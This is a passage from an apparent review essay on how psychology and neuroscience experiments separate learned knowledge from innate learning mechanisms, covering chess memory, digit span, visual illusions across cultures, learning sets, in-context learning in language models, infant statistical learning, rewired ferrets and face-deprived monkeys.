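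The hypothalamus may therefore matter more for why a baby seeks milk, warmth or company than for how the baby sucks or turns its head. This would fit Leopold and Averbeck's description of the hypothalamus as a tutor. But most experiments on infant cognition test whether babies can tell things apart, so they provide little evidence about the hypothalamus. The evidence supports describing newborn behaviour as "mostly brainstem", but adding "and hypothalamus" also relies on a plausible view of what motivates newborns.

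### Which ages and measures the claim covers

How far the claim holds depends on what the researchers measured as well as on the baby's age.

| Measure | When control from below the cortex is the best assumption | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Sucking and facial movements | The first weeks, and probably the first few months | Newborns suck differently for sounds they have learned |
| Following a moving face | The first month | EEG suggests that the cortex also responds to faces |
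| Looking at one display longer than another | The first two months or so, with growing doubt after that | Nobody has tested directly when the cortex gains control of the eyes |
| Reaching and grasping | Until about six months | The human age is an estimate from other species, strokes and indirect measures |
| EEG and fMRI | Not applicable, since these measure activity and not behaviour | Activity in the cortex may be learned, and may not affect what the baby does |

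In infants between about three and six months old, researchers should not assume that the cortex does or does not produce a behaviour. After six months, cortical involvement becomes increasingly plausible, and researchers would need direct evidence to attribute an unlearned ability to the brainstem.

The argument that an experiment on infants mostly reveals hardwired circuits applies to newborns and perhaps to babies of one or two months, but not to most of the infants that psychologists study. Aslin and colleagues point out that relatively few studies of infant cognition test babies under four months. The babies in the original experiment on helpers and hinderers were six and ten months old, and those in Marcus and colleagues' study of rule learning were seven months old. Babies of these ages have had months to learn, and their cortex may well be helping to control what they do.

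## Separating what adults know from how they learn

Earlier learning complicates studies of infants a few months old, and studies of adults far more. Nobody has a record of everything a forty-year-old has seen, practised and been taught. Psychologists can still estimate how much an adult's performance depends on that experience by changing a task so that the experience no longer helps. Three well-known experiments did this with chess, memory for numbers and a video game.

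### Chess masters and shuffled boards

In the 1960s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot reported that chess masters could look at a position for about five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly. Weaker players could not, which might suggest that masters have better memories. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated his test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, and then tried to reproduce them on an empty board. The players also saw boards with the same pieces placed at random.

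On the real positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about 8, and the beginner about 4. On the random boards, skill made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

Chase and Simon explain this by *chunks*, familiar groups of pieces that a player recognises as a unit. If short-term memory holds about five chunks and a master's chunks contain four or five pieces each, the master can remember 20 or more pieces with no more capacity than anyone else. Timing gives this some support, since players put down several pieces in quick succession and then paused, as if retrieving one group after another. Remembering a particular game seems to matter much less. In a further test the master recognised four of nine positions but reproduced those only slightly better than the other five (83% against 79% correct).

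The players' later attempts are more informative about learning. Anyone who made a mistake cleared the board and looked again for five seconds. The master added about four pieces with each further look, while the other two, who had more left to learn, added five or six. This difference disappeared once they reached the master's starting level. Although the master's first attempt was four times as good as the beginner's, there was no sign that he learned a position faster from a comparable starting point.

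The experiment had only one player at each level, and each tried to memorise only two random middle-game boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, combined results from many experiments and found that stronger players do have an advantage on random boards. The advantage is slight, and small experiments could easily miss it, as the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* explains. A player who knows thousands of patterns will recognise a few that appear on a random board by chance, so the advantage need not come from a better memory.

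### A memory span of 79 digits

A digit-span test measures how many random digits a person can repeat after hearing them once. Most adults manage about seven, and psychologists often treat the result as a measure of short-term memory capacity. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who practised this test for more than 230 hours. He heard one digit per second, and each sequence was one digit longer than the last if he had repeated that one correctly, or one digit shorter if he had made a mistake. His span rose from 7 digits to 79. In *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, Chase and Ericsson reported that he had reached 70 digits after 18 months, with no evidence that he was approaching a limit.

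The student was a keen runner, and he remembered groups of three or four digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group didn't make sense as a running time, he used an age or a date instead. He also arranged the groups in a hierarchy to recall them in the right order. When the researchers switched him from digits to letters after about three months of practice, he could repeat only about six letters.

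If practice had enlarged his short-term memory, he should have remembered more letters too. Instead, he had learned to store digits in long-term memory, using a system that depended on facts about running he knew before the study. The test therefore measured something close to his short-term capacity at the start, but mainly learned content by the end.

Other people can learn such a system from instruction. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes a programme for two people with average spans, who practised on strings of 80 to 90 digits. They learned to turn digits into historical dates or concrete nouns and to imagine each one at a place along a familiar route.

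### A video game without its cues

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much adults rely on prior knowledge when they play an unfamiliar game. The player had to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The researchers told players the controls but not the goal. They altered the game, usually so that one kind of prior knowledge no longer helped. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version.

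| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as a coin for the creature | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As above with textured space, but every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
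| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 players did so when both were shown as plain blocks. Players evidently used their knowledge of keys and doors to guess the goal. Broader expectations mattered even more, such as the expectation that anything distinct from the background is worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike.

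The altered games could also be harder to see, so the hidden cues might not be the whole explanation. Dubey and colleagues checked this with a learning program that started with no knowledge of the world, using a smaller game because the program could not solve the full one. Hiding what objects were, where they were or what they could be used for made no significant difference to the program. Making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of actions it needed, probably because its convolutional network was built to treat similar images alike. However, the researchers averaged only five successful runs for each version, so they could have missed moderate effects.

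The figure of 20 minutes is also uncertain. Many people gave up on the hardest version, even after the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and nobody could play for more than 30 minutes. If the slowest players were the most likely to give up, the true average would be higher. In the version with unusual ladders, the ladders looked normal and differed only in the key presses needed to climb them, so players took longer partly because they had to learn a new skill.

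Even without these cues, people seem to learn faster than the program did. In an early comparison on a small game, people needed about 3,000 key inputs in just under a minute, while the program needed about 4 million. At the same rate, 20 minutes of play on a larger game would take roughly 60,000 inputs, still far fewer than the program needed. But this remaining advantage does not measure the human learning algorithm, because the players still knew that objects fall, that the left arrow usually moves a character left and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, the researchers themselves struggled to finish the game, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

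Knowledge can also make people look like poor learners. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess. Reaching her ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

The experiment also doesn't show which expectations are learned and which are innate. Dubey and colleagues point out that the expectations that mattered most in the game also appear earliest in infancy, starting with a basic notion of objects at about two months. With so few expectations to rank, the match could easily be a coincidence, and even a two-month-old has had time to learn.

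### Unfamiliar material and learning curves

The random chessboards and the disguised game both use unfamiliar material to reduce the influence of learned content. The method goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in the 1880s memorised lists of meaningless syllables so that his knowledge of words would not help him. It never removes the influence of prior learning completely. In an exercise in Crump Lab's *Memory I*, learners recite rows of 13 random syllables until they can do so perfectly. The author removed every syllable that is a valid Scrabble word, but notes that other recognisable words may remain. Even a meaningless syllable contains familiar letters, and an adult can still apply a learned strategy, such as giving the list a rhythm.

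Making the material stranger also has a drawback. If the brain's learning algorithm works mainly by relating new things to old ones, it will perform worst on a task unrelated to anything the person knows, and might seem much slower than it is in ordinary life. The same trade-off applies to the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a test for AI systems that uses unfamiliar rules.

A second method is to compare how scores change with practice, rather than final scores. Chase and Simon's repeated trials show why this is useful, since the master's advantage was in his starting score. The earlier toy example also shows this, since learners A and B reached the same final score at different rates.

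Learned content can affect the rate of learning as well as its starting point. The runner's digit span rose steadily for months, but much of the rise came from refinements to his system, and someone with no interest in running might have improved at a different rate with the same learning algorithm. Averaging across individuals can also be misleading. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam showed in 2004 that individual animals often begin to respond quite suddenly, each at a different time, so their average is a smooth curve that describes none of them. A learning curve is therefore most informative when it comes from one individual and the researchers know what that individual could do beforehand.

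### Comparing cultures: the Müller-Lyer illusion

A third way to identify learned content is to compare people who grew up in different surroundings. The most famous example uses the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have short fins at their ends. The line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the line whose fins fold back over it like arrowheads. The Society Pages, a sociology website, reports that the average American undergraduate judges the lines equal only when the shorter-looking one is about a fifth longer than the other.

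*The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception* (Segall, Campbell and Herskovits, 1968) summarises a six-year study of the illusion. Fieldworkers showed drawings to 1,878 people in the United States and 14 locations outside Europe. People in the American and European samples gave significantly more answers that fitted the illusion than people in the non-Western samples. In a few groups, including San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, the illusion seemed almost absent.

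Segall and colleagues suggested that people who live among rectangular buildings learn to interpret such lines as corners. Fins that spread outwards resemble the far corner of a room, and fins that fold back resemble the near corner of a building seen from outside. If two lines form equally long images on the retina but one seems further away, the brain makes that one look longer, as it would have to be in reality. People might also learn this habit from perspective drawings. Segall and colleagues concluded that the basic process of perception is the same everywhere and "only the contents differ". On this account, the illusion reflects learned content.

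Their best evidence came from another illusion, in which a vertical line looks longer than an equal horizontal one. Here the difference was reversed, and many of the non-Western groups were more susceptible than the Americans and Europeans. If the non-Western groups had simply been less used to tests or less willing to guess, we would expect similar differences on both illusions.

Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the Müller-Lyer illusion almost certainly does not have a cultural origin. Their first evidence comes from other species. Guppies were trained to swim towards the longer of two lines for food. When shown the illusion, they chose the line that looks longer to people. The fish had grown up in a tank with gravel and plants, where they could have seen corners from the inside but never from the outside. Pigeons, parakeets and capuchin monkeys also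 seem to see the illusion.

The illusion also works with curves or dots in place of straight fins, and people experience it when they feel raised lines with a finger. In one comparison, cancelling the illusion took a difference in length of about 30% by touch and 28% by sight. People blind from birth experience the illusion by touch, and nine children who had just gained sight through surgery all experienced it by sight.

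Amir and Firestone also find problems in the cross-cultural data. In 1905 the British anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found the strongest illusion among the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the Indian jungle. A later study in South Africa found that rural Xhosa people were more susceptible than urban ones. Even in the study by Segall and colleagues, the Bété of the Ivory Coast had rectangular houses and a weak illusion, whereas the Zulu lived mostly in round houses and were slightly above average. Some fieldworkers could not be sure what their interpreters had told people, and one admitted feeling an urge to correct unexpected answers.

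The dispute over excluded data is harder to settle. Segall and colleagues excluded the answers of people who seemed confused or biased, which in some groups meant more than half the sample. Amir and Firestone note that including everyone would have moved the Zulu closer to the Western groups. Segall and colleagues say that analysing all 1,878 people gave substantially the same results. Both can be true, because one group can move a long way without changing the overall pattern, but this makes the position of any single group unreliable.

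Amir and Firestone make a strong case against the carpentered-corners explanation, but not all their arguments show that the illusion is unlearned. For example, they cite Howe and Purves, who measured distances in photographs of natural scenes and found that lines with spreading fins tend to come from longer objects. If grass, trees and hills contain this regularity, people everywhere could learn it. Amir and Firestone think it more plausible that evolution built the regularity into vision, but the photographs fit both explanations. Blind people might also learn the illusion by touch. The newly sighted children are better evidence against visual learning, although some may have been able to tell light from dark before surgery.

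Experience could also change the strength of an illusion without creating it. PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* describes a study that compared groups matched for social and economic status and found no evidence that learning to read changes how people see illusions, including this one. Many other influences remain possible.

In the continuing argument about culture and vision, *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, a reply to Amir and Firestone, reports large differences on several other illusions between people in Britain and the United States, a Namibian town and Namibian villages. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* covers a similarly broad set of illusions. The most striking result comes from the Coffer illusion, a pattern in which people can see either rectangles or circles. In *Major urban-rural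 differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of British and American participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba people from traditional villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw them first.

A few confused answers can't explain a difference this large. But both shapes are present in the Coffer pattern, so the groups may differ in what they attend to rather than in how their eyes and early visual areas work. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* describes a comparison of American and Chinese adults that supports this distinction. The two groups did not differ strongly on a size illusion, but they did in how they described pictures. Americans said more about the main object, and Chinese participants said more about the background.

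A difference between cultures is good evidence of learned content only if the test worked equally well in both. A similarity is even harder to interpret, because people in every culture see objects fall and faces turn, and could all have learned the same thing. Amir and Firestone mention a computer model of the visual system that shows the Müller-Lyer illusion, possibly as a by-product of its architecture. If people see the illusion for the same reason, it would be a clue to the inductive bias of the system that learns, rather than evidence of learned content or a hardwired response.

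### When adults have learned how to learn

The methods described so far assume that removing an adult's knowledge exposes the learning process. That assumption fails if the learning process the adult uses in the test was itself learned.

The psychologist Harry Harlow demonstrated the problem in 1949. He gave monkeys a choice between two objects, one of which covered a piece of food. The food stayed under the same object for several trials, and then Harlow replaced both objects with new ones. On the first trial with each pair, the monkey could only guess. After that, it had enough information to choose correctly on every remaining trial with that pair. If the first object it chose covered food, it should choose that object again, and otherwise it should switch.

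At first, Harlow's monkeys took many trials to learn which object to choose, and they did little better than chance on the second trial. After about 300 problems, they chose correctly on the second trial more than 90% of the time. Harlow called this acquired ability a *learning set*. The monkeys had learned a rule for solving this kind of problem through a much slower process, but a researcher who tested them only at the end would conclude that they learn from a single example.

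Comparisons between species can go wrong in the same way. Rats are poor at forming learning sets on visual problems, but in 1974 Slotnick and Katz found that they form them quickly with smells. Anyone who compared monkeys and rats only on visual problems could have mistaken a difference in their senses for a difference in how they learn.

Jane Wang and colleagues proposed a mechanism in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). Their account starts from a standard rule for learning from reward. If *V* is the reward an animal expects and *r* is the reward it gets, the *reward-prediction error* is *r* − *V*. The animal then changes its expectation by a fraction *a* of the error:

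new *V* = *V* + *a* × (*r* − *V*)

The three imaginary learners in the earlier toy example followed this rule, with *r* as the target. Wang and colleagues suggest that dopamine carries such errors and so slowly adjusts connections in the prefrontal cortex over many tasks. Because the prefrontal cortex has loops of connections, its activity can also hold information about recent choices and rewards. The slow process shapes these loops so that the activity itself works as a second, faster learning procedure.

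To test the idea, they trained a simulated network with loops of this kind on many versions of Harlow's problem, then froze its connections and gave it new pictures. It still chose correctly from the second trial onwards, even though the algorithm that had trained it was switched off. In another simulation, the trained network learned faster when rewards changed often than when they were stable, as people do. A psychologist who estimated *a* from this network's choices would be measuring a strategy it had learned rather than the rule that had trained it.

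The simulations show only that the brain could work this way. The idea fits Byrnes's division of the brain well, since the cortex would have learned the fast procedure from scratch. It also makes adult data harder to use. A university student has spent years on school tests, puzzles and games, and any of these could have taught a general strategy that the student now applies to a psychologist's task.

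Large language models are a parallel case in which engineers know the original learning algorithm exactly. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts text better. Afterwards, with its weights fixed, the model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*. No engineer wrote a procedure for this. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of images and labels. In-context learning developed when the same items tended to appear in clusters and many items were rare, but not when the data lacked these properties. Depending on the data, the same training algorithm could therefore produce a model that learned from its prompt or one that did not.

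The amount of training also matters. Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) that in small transformers, in-context learning can emerge and later fade as a strategy that relies more on information stored in the weights replaces it. Testing such a model at two points in training would suggest two different learning algorithms, although the same one trained the model throughout.

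Jacob Russin, Ellie Pavlick and Michael Frank applied the comparison directly to people in 2025. People tend to learn a task governed by a simple rule better when related examples are grouped in blocks, but they often learn a task without such a rule better when the examples are mixed. Russin and colleagues obtained both effects from a single network that could learn in context and by changing its weights, so the effects need not come from two separate learning systems in the brain. An experiment that finds two styles of learning in adults therefore does not show that both styles are innate.

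The parallel is limited because a language model loses what it has learned in context when the conversation ends, unless someone stores it, whereas an adult can remember a new word for decades. Brain activity alone cannot preserve a memory that long, so the adult brain must also have changed its connections. Fast performance during an experiment may come from a learned strategy, but what the person still remembers a month later also depends on the process that changes connections.

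### What adult data can still rule out

The best clues to the learning algorithm are the regularities in adult learning that stay much the same when the content changes, such as limits on memory. The chess master had almost no advantage on random boards, and the runner could repeat only six letters. Even after months of practice, he grouped digits only in threes and fours. Later versions of the chunking theory also limit the speed of learning by assuming that a person needs about eight seconds to store a new chunk in long-term memory. A model of human learning that memorised random boards at a glance would be wrong.

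We may still learn little from these limits about the rule for changing connections. A small short-term memory could come from the way the brain holds information for a few seconds. An engineer who wants a machine that learns as flexibly as a person might have no reason to copy this limit.

Forgetting is more useful for testing theories of how people learn. Ebbinghaus found that he forgot a list quickly at first and then more slowly, and Murre and Dros obtained a similar curve when they repeated his experiment in 2015. People also remember material longer if they space out their practice, as do many other animals. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a simple neural network on one set of facts and then on another. It lost almost all of the first set, far more than people do in comparable experiments. This result ruled out that kind of network, trained in that way, as a complete account of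 human memory. Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the problem, such as mixing in old examples, so the result does not show what the brain does instead.

The evidence about reward-prediction errors comes closest to revealing the learning rule itself. In experiments that Schultz, Dayan and Montague described in 1997, dopamine neurons in monkeys fired when the animals received unexpected juice. Once a light reliably preceded the juice, the neurons fired at the light instead. If the juice then didn't arrive, their activity dropped when it was due. Neurons that signal the difference between actual and predicted reward would behave this way. The monkeys were not infants, and the experimenters had taught them what the light meant, so the finding shows that adult experiments can reveal part of a learning algorithm.

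However, the prediction in the formula depends on what the animal knows. Wang and colleagues' network produced prediction errors that reflected what it had learned about the task. The size of the error on a particular trial may therefore reflect learned content, while the way errors change as the reward becomes predictable reveals more about the learning rule. Dopamine signals also don't show how the rest of the brain uses them to change billions of connections.

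Adult data are thus more useful for ruling out candidate algorithms than for identifying the right one. They give the strongest evidence about the algorithm when a pattern appears with different materials, in different cultures and in other species, because a learned strategy is then less likely to explain it. They are least useful for explaining how people learn some things from so few examples, the question that interests AI researchers most. An adult who learns a new card game from one demonstration may have an exceptionally efficient learning algorithm, or may have played enough other games to know what to look for. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of those earlier games and of everything else that prepared the player for them.

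## Controlling experience so that learning itself shows

Researchers can choose what a learner experiences during a study, even though they cannot reconstruct everything that person has learned before. If they give two similar groups different experiences and the groups then behave differently, the difference is evidence of learning. These experiences can last anywhere from two minutes to a whole childhood. A short one is easy to control but leaves the learner's earlier history in place. A long one replaces more of that history, but gives the brain time to grow and adapt in ways the researchers did not plan.

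### Finding words in two minutes

People do not pause between words when they speak, so a baby has to work out where each word begins and ends. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested whether eight-month-olds could do this from the order of the syllables alone. They invented four words, including "bidaku" and "padoti", and a speech synthesiser read them in random order for two minutes without pauses. Each word came up 45 times and never twice in a row.

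The only clue to the boundaries was the *transitional probability*, the chance that one syllable follows another:

transitional probability of XY = (times that Y follows X) ÷ (times that X occurs)

"Da" followed "bi" all 45 times, a probability of 1. "Ku" ended a word, and any of the three other words could come next, so "pa" followed "ku" only about 15 times in 45, a probability of one third. A learner could therefore find the words by placing a boundary wherever the probability drops.

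The researchers then repeated single three-syllable items and measured how long the babies looked towards the sound. The babies listened longer to new combinations of syllables than to the words. In a second experiment, babies also listened longer to part-words, which joined the end of one word to the start of another, than to words (about 7.6 seconds against 6.8). The words for half of the babies were part-words for the other half, so the sounds themselves cannot explain the preference.

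*Structured Sequence Learning* describes a later experiment that controlled how often syllable pairs occurred, to test whether babies had only noticed that some pairs were more common. Two of the words occurred 90 times each and the other two 45 times each. A pair that crossed the boundary between the frequent words then occurred about as often as a pair inside a rare word, but its transitional probability was 0.5 instead of 1. The babies still told words from part-words.

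As in the earlier study of rule learning, what the babies learned came from the session, but months of hearing speech may have affected how they learned it. Newborns have heard much less speech, and *Statistical language learning in neonates revealed by event-related brain potentials* found signs of this kind of learning in their brain activity. *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech* reports that newborns track the probabilities even while asleep, but remember only the first syllable of each word. Detecting the pattern may therefore need little practice, while memory for whole words improves later.

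*Statistical Learning Across Development* describes similar experiments with adults and first-graders. Success at every age would be consistent with a learning process that changes little as people develop, but different processes could also produce it.

Babies can use what they learn in such a session for other purposes. In *Infants Generalize Representations of Statistically Segmented Words*, 11-month-olds recognised the words in a new voice, and 17-month-olds learned them as names for objects. However, the older infants also accepted as names common sequences that crossed word boundaries. The infants had evidently stored more than the sound of one voice, but what they stored was not limited to words.

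### Kicking to move a mobile

In the late 1960s the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier found a way to study learning in babies who are too young to reach for things. A researcher ties one end of a ribbon to the baby's ankle and the other to a stand, and counts how often the baby kicks. The researcher then moves the second end from the stand to a mobile above the cot, so that harder and more frequent kicks make the mobile move more. After several minutes the researcher disconnects the mobile and counts the kicks again.

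When kicking moves a mobile, three-month-olds usually end up kicking much more than they did at first. Researchers often count a baby as having learned if its kicking rate reaches one and a half times its starting value. Babies who watch a mobile that moves regardless of what they do show no comparable rise, so excitement alone does not explain the increase. After two short sessions, three-month-olds typically remember the link between kicking and the mobile's movement for about a week, and two-month-olds for a day or two.

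All three sources of behaviour contribute here. Babies don't have to learn to kick, and they probably don't have to learn to find the moving mobile rewarding. Their learning shows in how often they kick once the researcher has linked kicking to the mobile's movement. But the cortex probably has little control over a three-month-old's legs, so the learning may happen in the striatum, cerebellum or brainstem, and the task may not show how the cortex learns.

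The task also doesn't show that babies understand that they are moving the mobile. In 2018 Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues simulated a simple robot baby that repeated movements that were followed by interesting sights. Like babies, it moved more when they connected it to the mobile, although it had no representation of causing anything.

These two tasks show that the claim that infant experiments mostly reveal hardwired behaviour applies only to experiments that test babies once and compare their reactions to different displays. Experiments that give babies different experiences can reveal learning at almost any age, even if they measure a hardwired response such as turning towards something new.

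### Seeing for the first time at school age

In the seventeenth century William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether a man born blind, who knew a cube and a sphere by touch, could tell them apart by looking if he suddenly gained sight. Project Prakash, which finds and treats blind children in India, made it possible to test a similar question. In 2011 its researchers reported on five patients aged 8 to 17, four born with dense cataracts and one with clouded corneas. Before surgery, they could tell light from dark but not distinguish shapes.

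Within 48 hours of surgery on the first eye, each patient examined one large toy shape and then picked it out from a pair, in a test that used 20 pairs. Patients were right 98% of the time when they used touch both times and 92% when they used sight both times. When they felt the first shape and then chose by sight, they scored 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers tested three patients again with new shapes. Their scores had improved significantly, in one case after five days, without any training beyond ordinary life.

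A teenager's brain changes little through growth in five days, so the improvement almost certainly came from visual experience. It is less clear what the patients learned. They could have passed the sight-only test by comparing flat outlines, even if they could not yet see the shapes as solid objects. They would then have failed at first because of poor vision rather than a missing link between sight and touch. The researchers thought this explanation less likely, because other newly sighted people took months, not days, to learn to separate objects from their surroundings. A test with flat raised outlines would help settle the question, since recognising those does not require seeing depth.

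The speed of the improvement is also hard to interpret. These patients had spent years learning about shapes by touch, and the connections between sight and touch may already have been in place. The few days they took to improve are therefore not a measure of how long the same skill would take to learn from nothing.

Other findings make it risky to generalise from this one. Newly sighted children experience the Müller-Lyer illusion straight away, so they do not have to learn everything about vision. In 2024 Elisabetta Versace and colleagues reported that chicks that had felt smooth or bumpy objects in the dark could use this experience when they first saw such objects. If chicks can match touch to sight without practice, human babies might have a similar ability that fades during years of blindness. The patients' failure shows that touch alone was not enough for them, but it does not show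 that a newborn would fail too.

### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

Ferrets are born with very immature brains, so surgeons can change where the nerves from their eyes connect. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on day-old ferrets so that some of these nerves grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound. Visual signals then reached the auditory cortex.

In Sharma, Angelucci and Sur's *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, neurons in the rewired auditory cortex formed groups that responded most strongly to lines at the same angle, much as they do in the visual cortex. Connections within the area also came to resemble those of the visual cortex, although the surgeons had not touched the cortex itself.

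Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur then tested what the ferrets experienced. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, they rewired only one side of each brain. They trained the ferrets to go left when the normal side received a light and right when they heard a sound. Then they presented a light to the rewired side. A ferret that experienced it as a sound should have gone right, but the ferrets went left.

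Two further results make it likely that the ferrets used their auditory cortex to detect the light. When the researchers destroyed the usual visual relay in the thalamus, the ferrets still detected the light. When they destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets detected light much less often but could still detect sound. The rewired pathway also let ferrets distinguish wide stripes from narrow ones, though less sharply than normal vision does.

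After the surgery changed its input, the auditory cortex came to do a different job, so the genome does not fix it as a device for hearing. This is what Byrnes would expect, and it fits cortical uniformity, at least for sensory areas. But the experiment does not show that the cortex started with nothing useful. The auditory and visual cortex might both have built-in circuits that pick out edges and contrasts in any input. Retinal waves could also have travelled along the diverted nerves and helped to organise the auditory cortex before the ferrets opened their eyes.

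Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, propose that every part of the cortex inherits a map-like layout, in which neighbouring neurons handle neighbouring parts of the input, and that experience determines what the neurons respond to. They interpret the result as the auditory cortex using its own inherited layout to process visual signals.

### Monkeys that had never seen a face

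Researchers who control what an animal sees from birth can remove one kind of experience and leave the rest. In Sugita's *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (2008), infant monkeys saw no faces for 6 to 24 months. They then preferred photographs of human and monkey faces, and could tell individual faces of either species apart. Each monkey next saw faces of only one species for a month, and afterwards told apart only faces of that species.

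This looks like an innate ability that experience narrows, as the review *Face processing in animal models* interprets it. But Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) object in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* that neither result was statistically significant before the monkeys saw faces. The monkeys had looked at faces more than objects on average, but the difference could have been chance, and a non-significant result in a small group is weak evidence either way.

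Arcaro and colleagues also raised three macaques themselves. The staff who fed and played with them wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. The researchers used fMRI to compare these monkeys' brains with those of four normally raised macaques while the animals looked at pictures. The scans began when the monkeys were about five months old at the earliest.

By 200 days of age, normally raised macaques have four or five *face patches*, areas of the cortex that respond more to faces than to objects. The three deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent patches or none. The researchers measured consistency by correlating response patterns across scanning sessions, leaving out areas that preferred objects. The average correlation was 0.72 in the normal monkeys and 0.02 in the deprived ones.

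The rest of the deprived monkeys' visual cortex seemed normal. They had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, and their maps of the visual field were intact, so deprivation had not damaged their vision in general. Arcaro and Livingstone add that the face patches never became as strong as in normal monkeys, even after the deprived monkeys had begun to see faces.

Arcaro and colleagues' result shows that face patches need experience to form or to survive, but does not fully settle which. The monkeys may have been born with face patches that were lost without use. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* provides evidence against this, as it followed four normally raised macaques from as early as 10 days old and found that the patches emerged over months. A precursor could still be too small for fMRI to detect, since other researchers have found single neurons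 that prefer faces in macaques less than six weeks old.

Experience with a category can also create a patch for it. Arcaro and Livingstone describe young monkeys that learned to distinguish human symbols and developed patches for them in consistent places. Children who had played the video game Pokémon a lot developed areas that responded to its characters. These cases are better evidence of general-purpose learning than the missing face patches are, because evolution cannot have prepared the cortex for either category. An animal that never saw a face would also lack face patches if it had a specialised face-learning system, because that system would have nothing to learn from.

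### Could an innate preference train the cortex?

Morton and Johnson's theory of newborn face preference could reconcile Sugita's behavioural result with the missing face patches in cortex. If macaques also have a hardwired face detector that guides what the cortex learns, a monkey raised without faces would still prefer them the first time it saw them, but its cortex would not yet have had the chance to form face patches.

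However, Arcaro and colleagues found no such preference. They recorded where the monkeys looked in 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands. All four normal monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. Masked people had fed and played with the deprived monkeys, so hands were probably the most interesting things they knew. The researchers concluded that looking at faces is learned.

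The result may not contradict Sugita's, because a monkey with a weak innate interest in faces and a strong learned interest in hands would look at the hands when both are in the picture. Sugita compared faces with objects that had no learned attraction. Pairing faces only with equally unfamiliar objects would be a fairer test of a weak preference.

The timing of the tests could matter too. Arcaro and colleagues showed the monkeys no faces before 90 days, to avoid giving them early experience. By a common rule of thumb, a macaque's visual system develops about four times as fast as a human's, so 90 days corresponds to about a year in a child. Newborn humans' tendency to follow faces declines in the second month, so an early preference in macaques might have disappeared by 90 days. *Face processing in animal models* cites evidence that three-week-old rhesus macaques raised without faces already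 have a rough representation of them. In *Experience-dependent changes in the development of face preferences in infant rhesus monkeys*, infants preferred their own species' faces from birth, but this preference later reversed.

An innate preference that disappears within 90 days cannot explain why Sugita's monkeys preferred faces at six months or later. Supporters of the hardwired account can argue that hands competed with faces for the attention of Arcaro's monkeys, or that the innate preference declined early, but each added explanation makes the account harder to refute. They could also cite a species difference, because Sugita's animals were Japanese macaques and Arcaro's were rhesus macaques.

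Arcaro and colleagues propose a simpler alternative. Newborn macaques already have maps of the visual field, and the parts that handle the centre of gaze tend to respond more strongly to small, curved shapes. If infants learn that faces matter and look straight at them, those parts will receive most of the input about faces and become face patches. The infant would still need an innate guide, such as an interest in movement or in being fed, but not an innate face detector.

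In both accounts, the cortex learns but depends on innate guidance, so the missing patches do not favour either. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to test face-deprived monkeys in their first days or weeks, using moving face-like patterns and equally attractive controls, and scan the same monkeys later. If the monkeys already preferred the face-like patterns at the first test, an innate preference would be much more likely.

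Upbringing may also shape what monkeys learn about faces once they have begun to see them. *Maternal care predicts facial expression processing in macaques* (2025) links differences in how macaques process expressions to the care their mothers gave them. The researchers did not decide how much care each infant received, so inherited differences could contribute to this link.

### Does the cortex really reorganise?

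Researchers often cite the rewired ferrets, together with studies of blindness and injury, as evidence that experience can give a piece of cortex a new function. Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* that in most such cases the brain strengthens responses that were already present, rather than creating a new function. They count a change as reorganisation only if an area receives a new kind of input, carries out a new computation, and uses it to guide behaviour.

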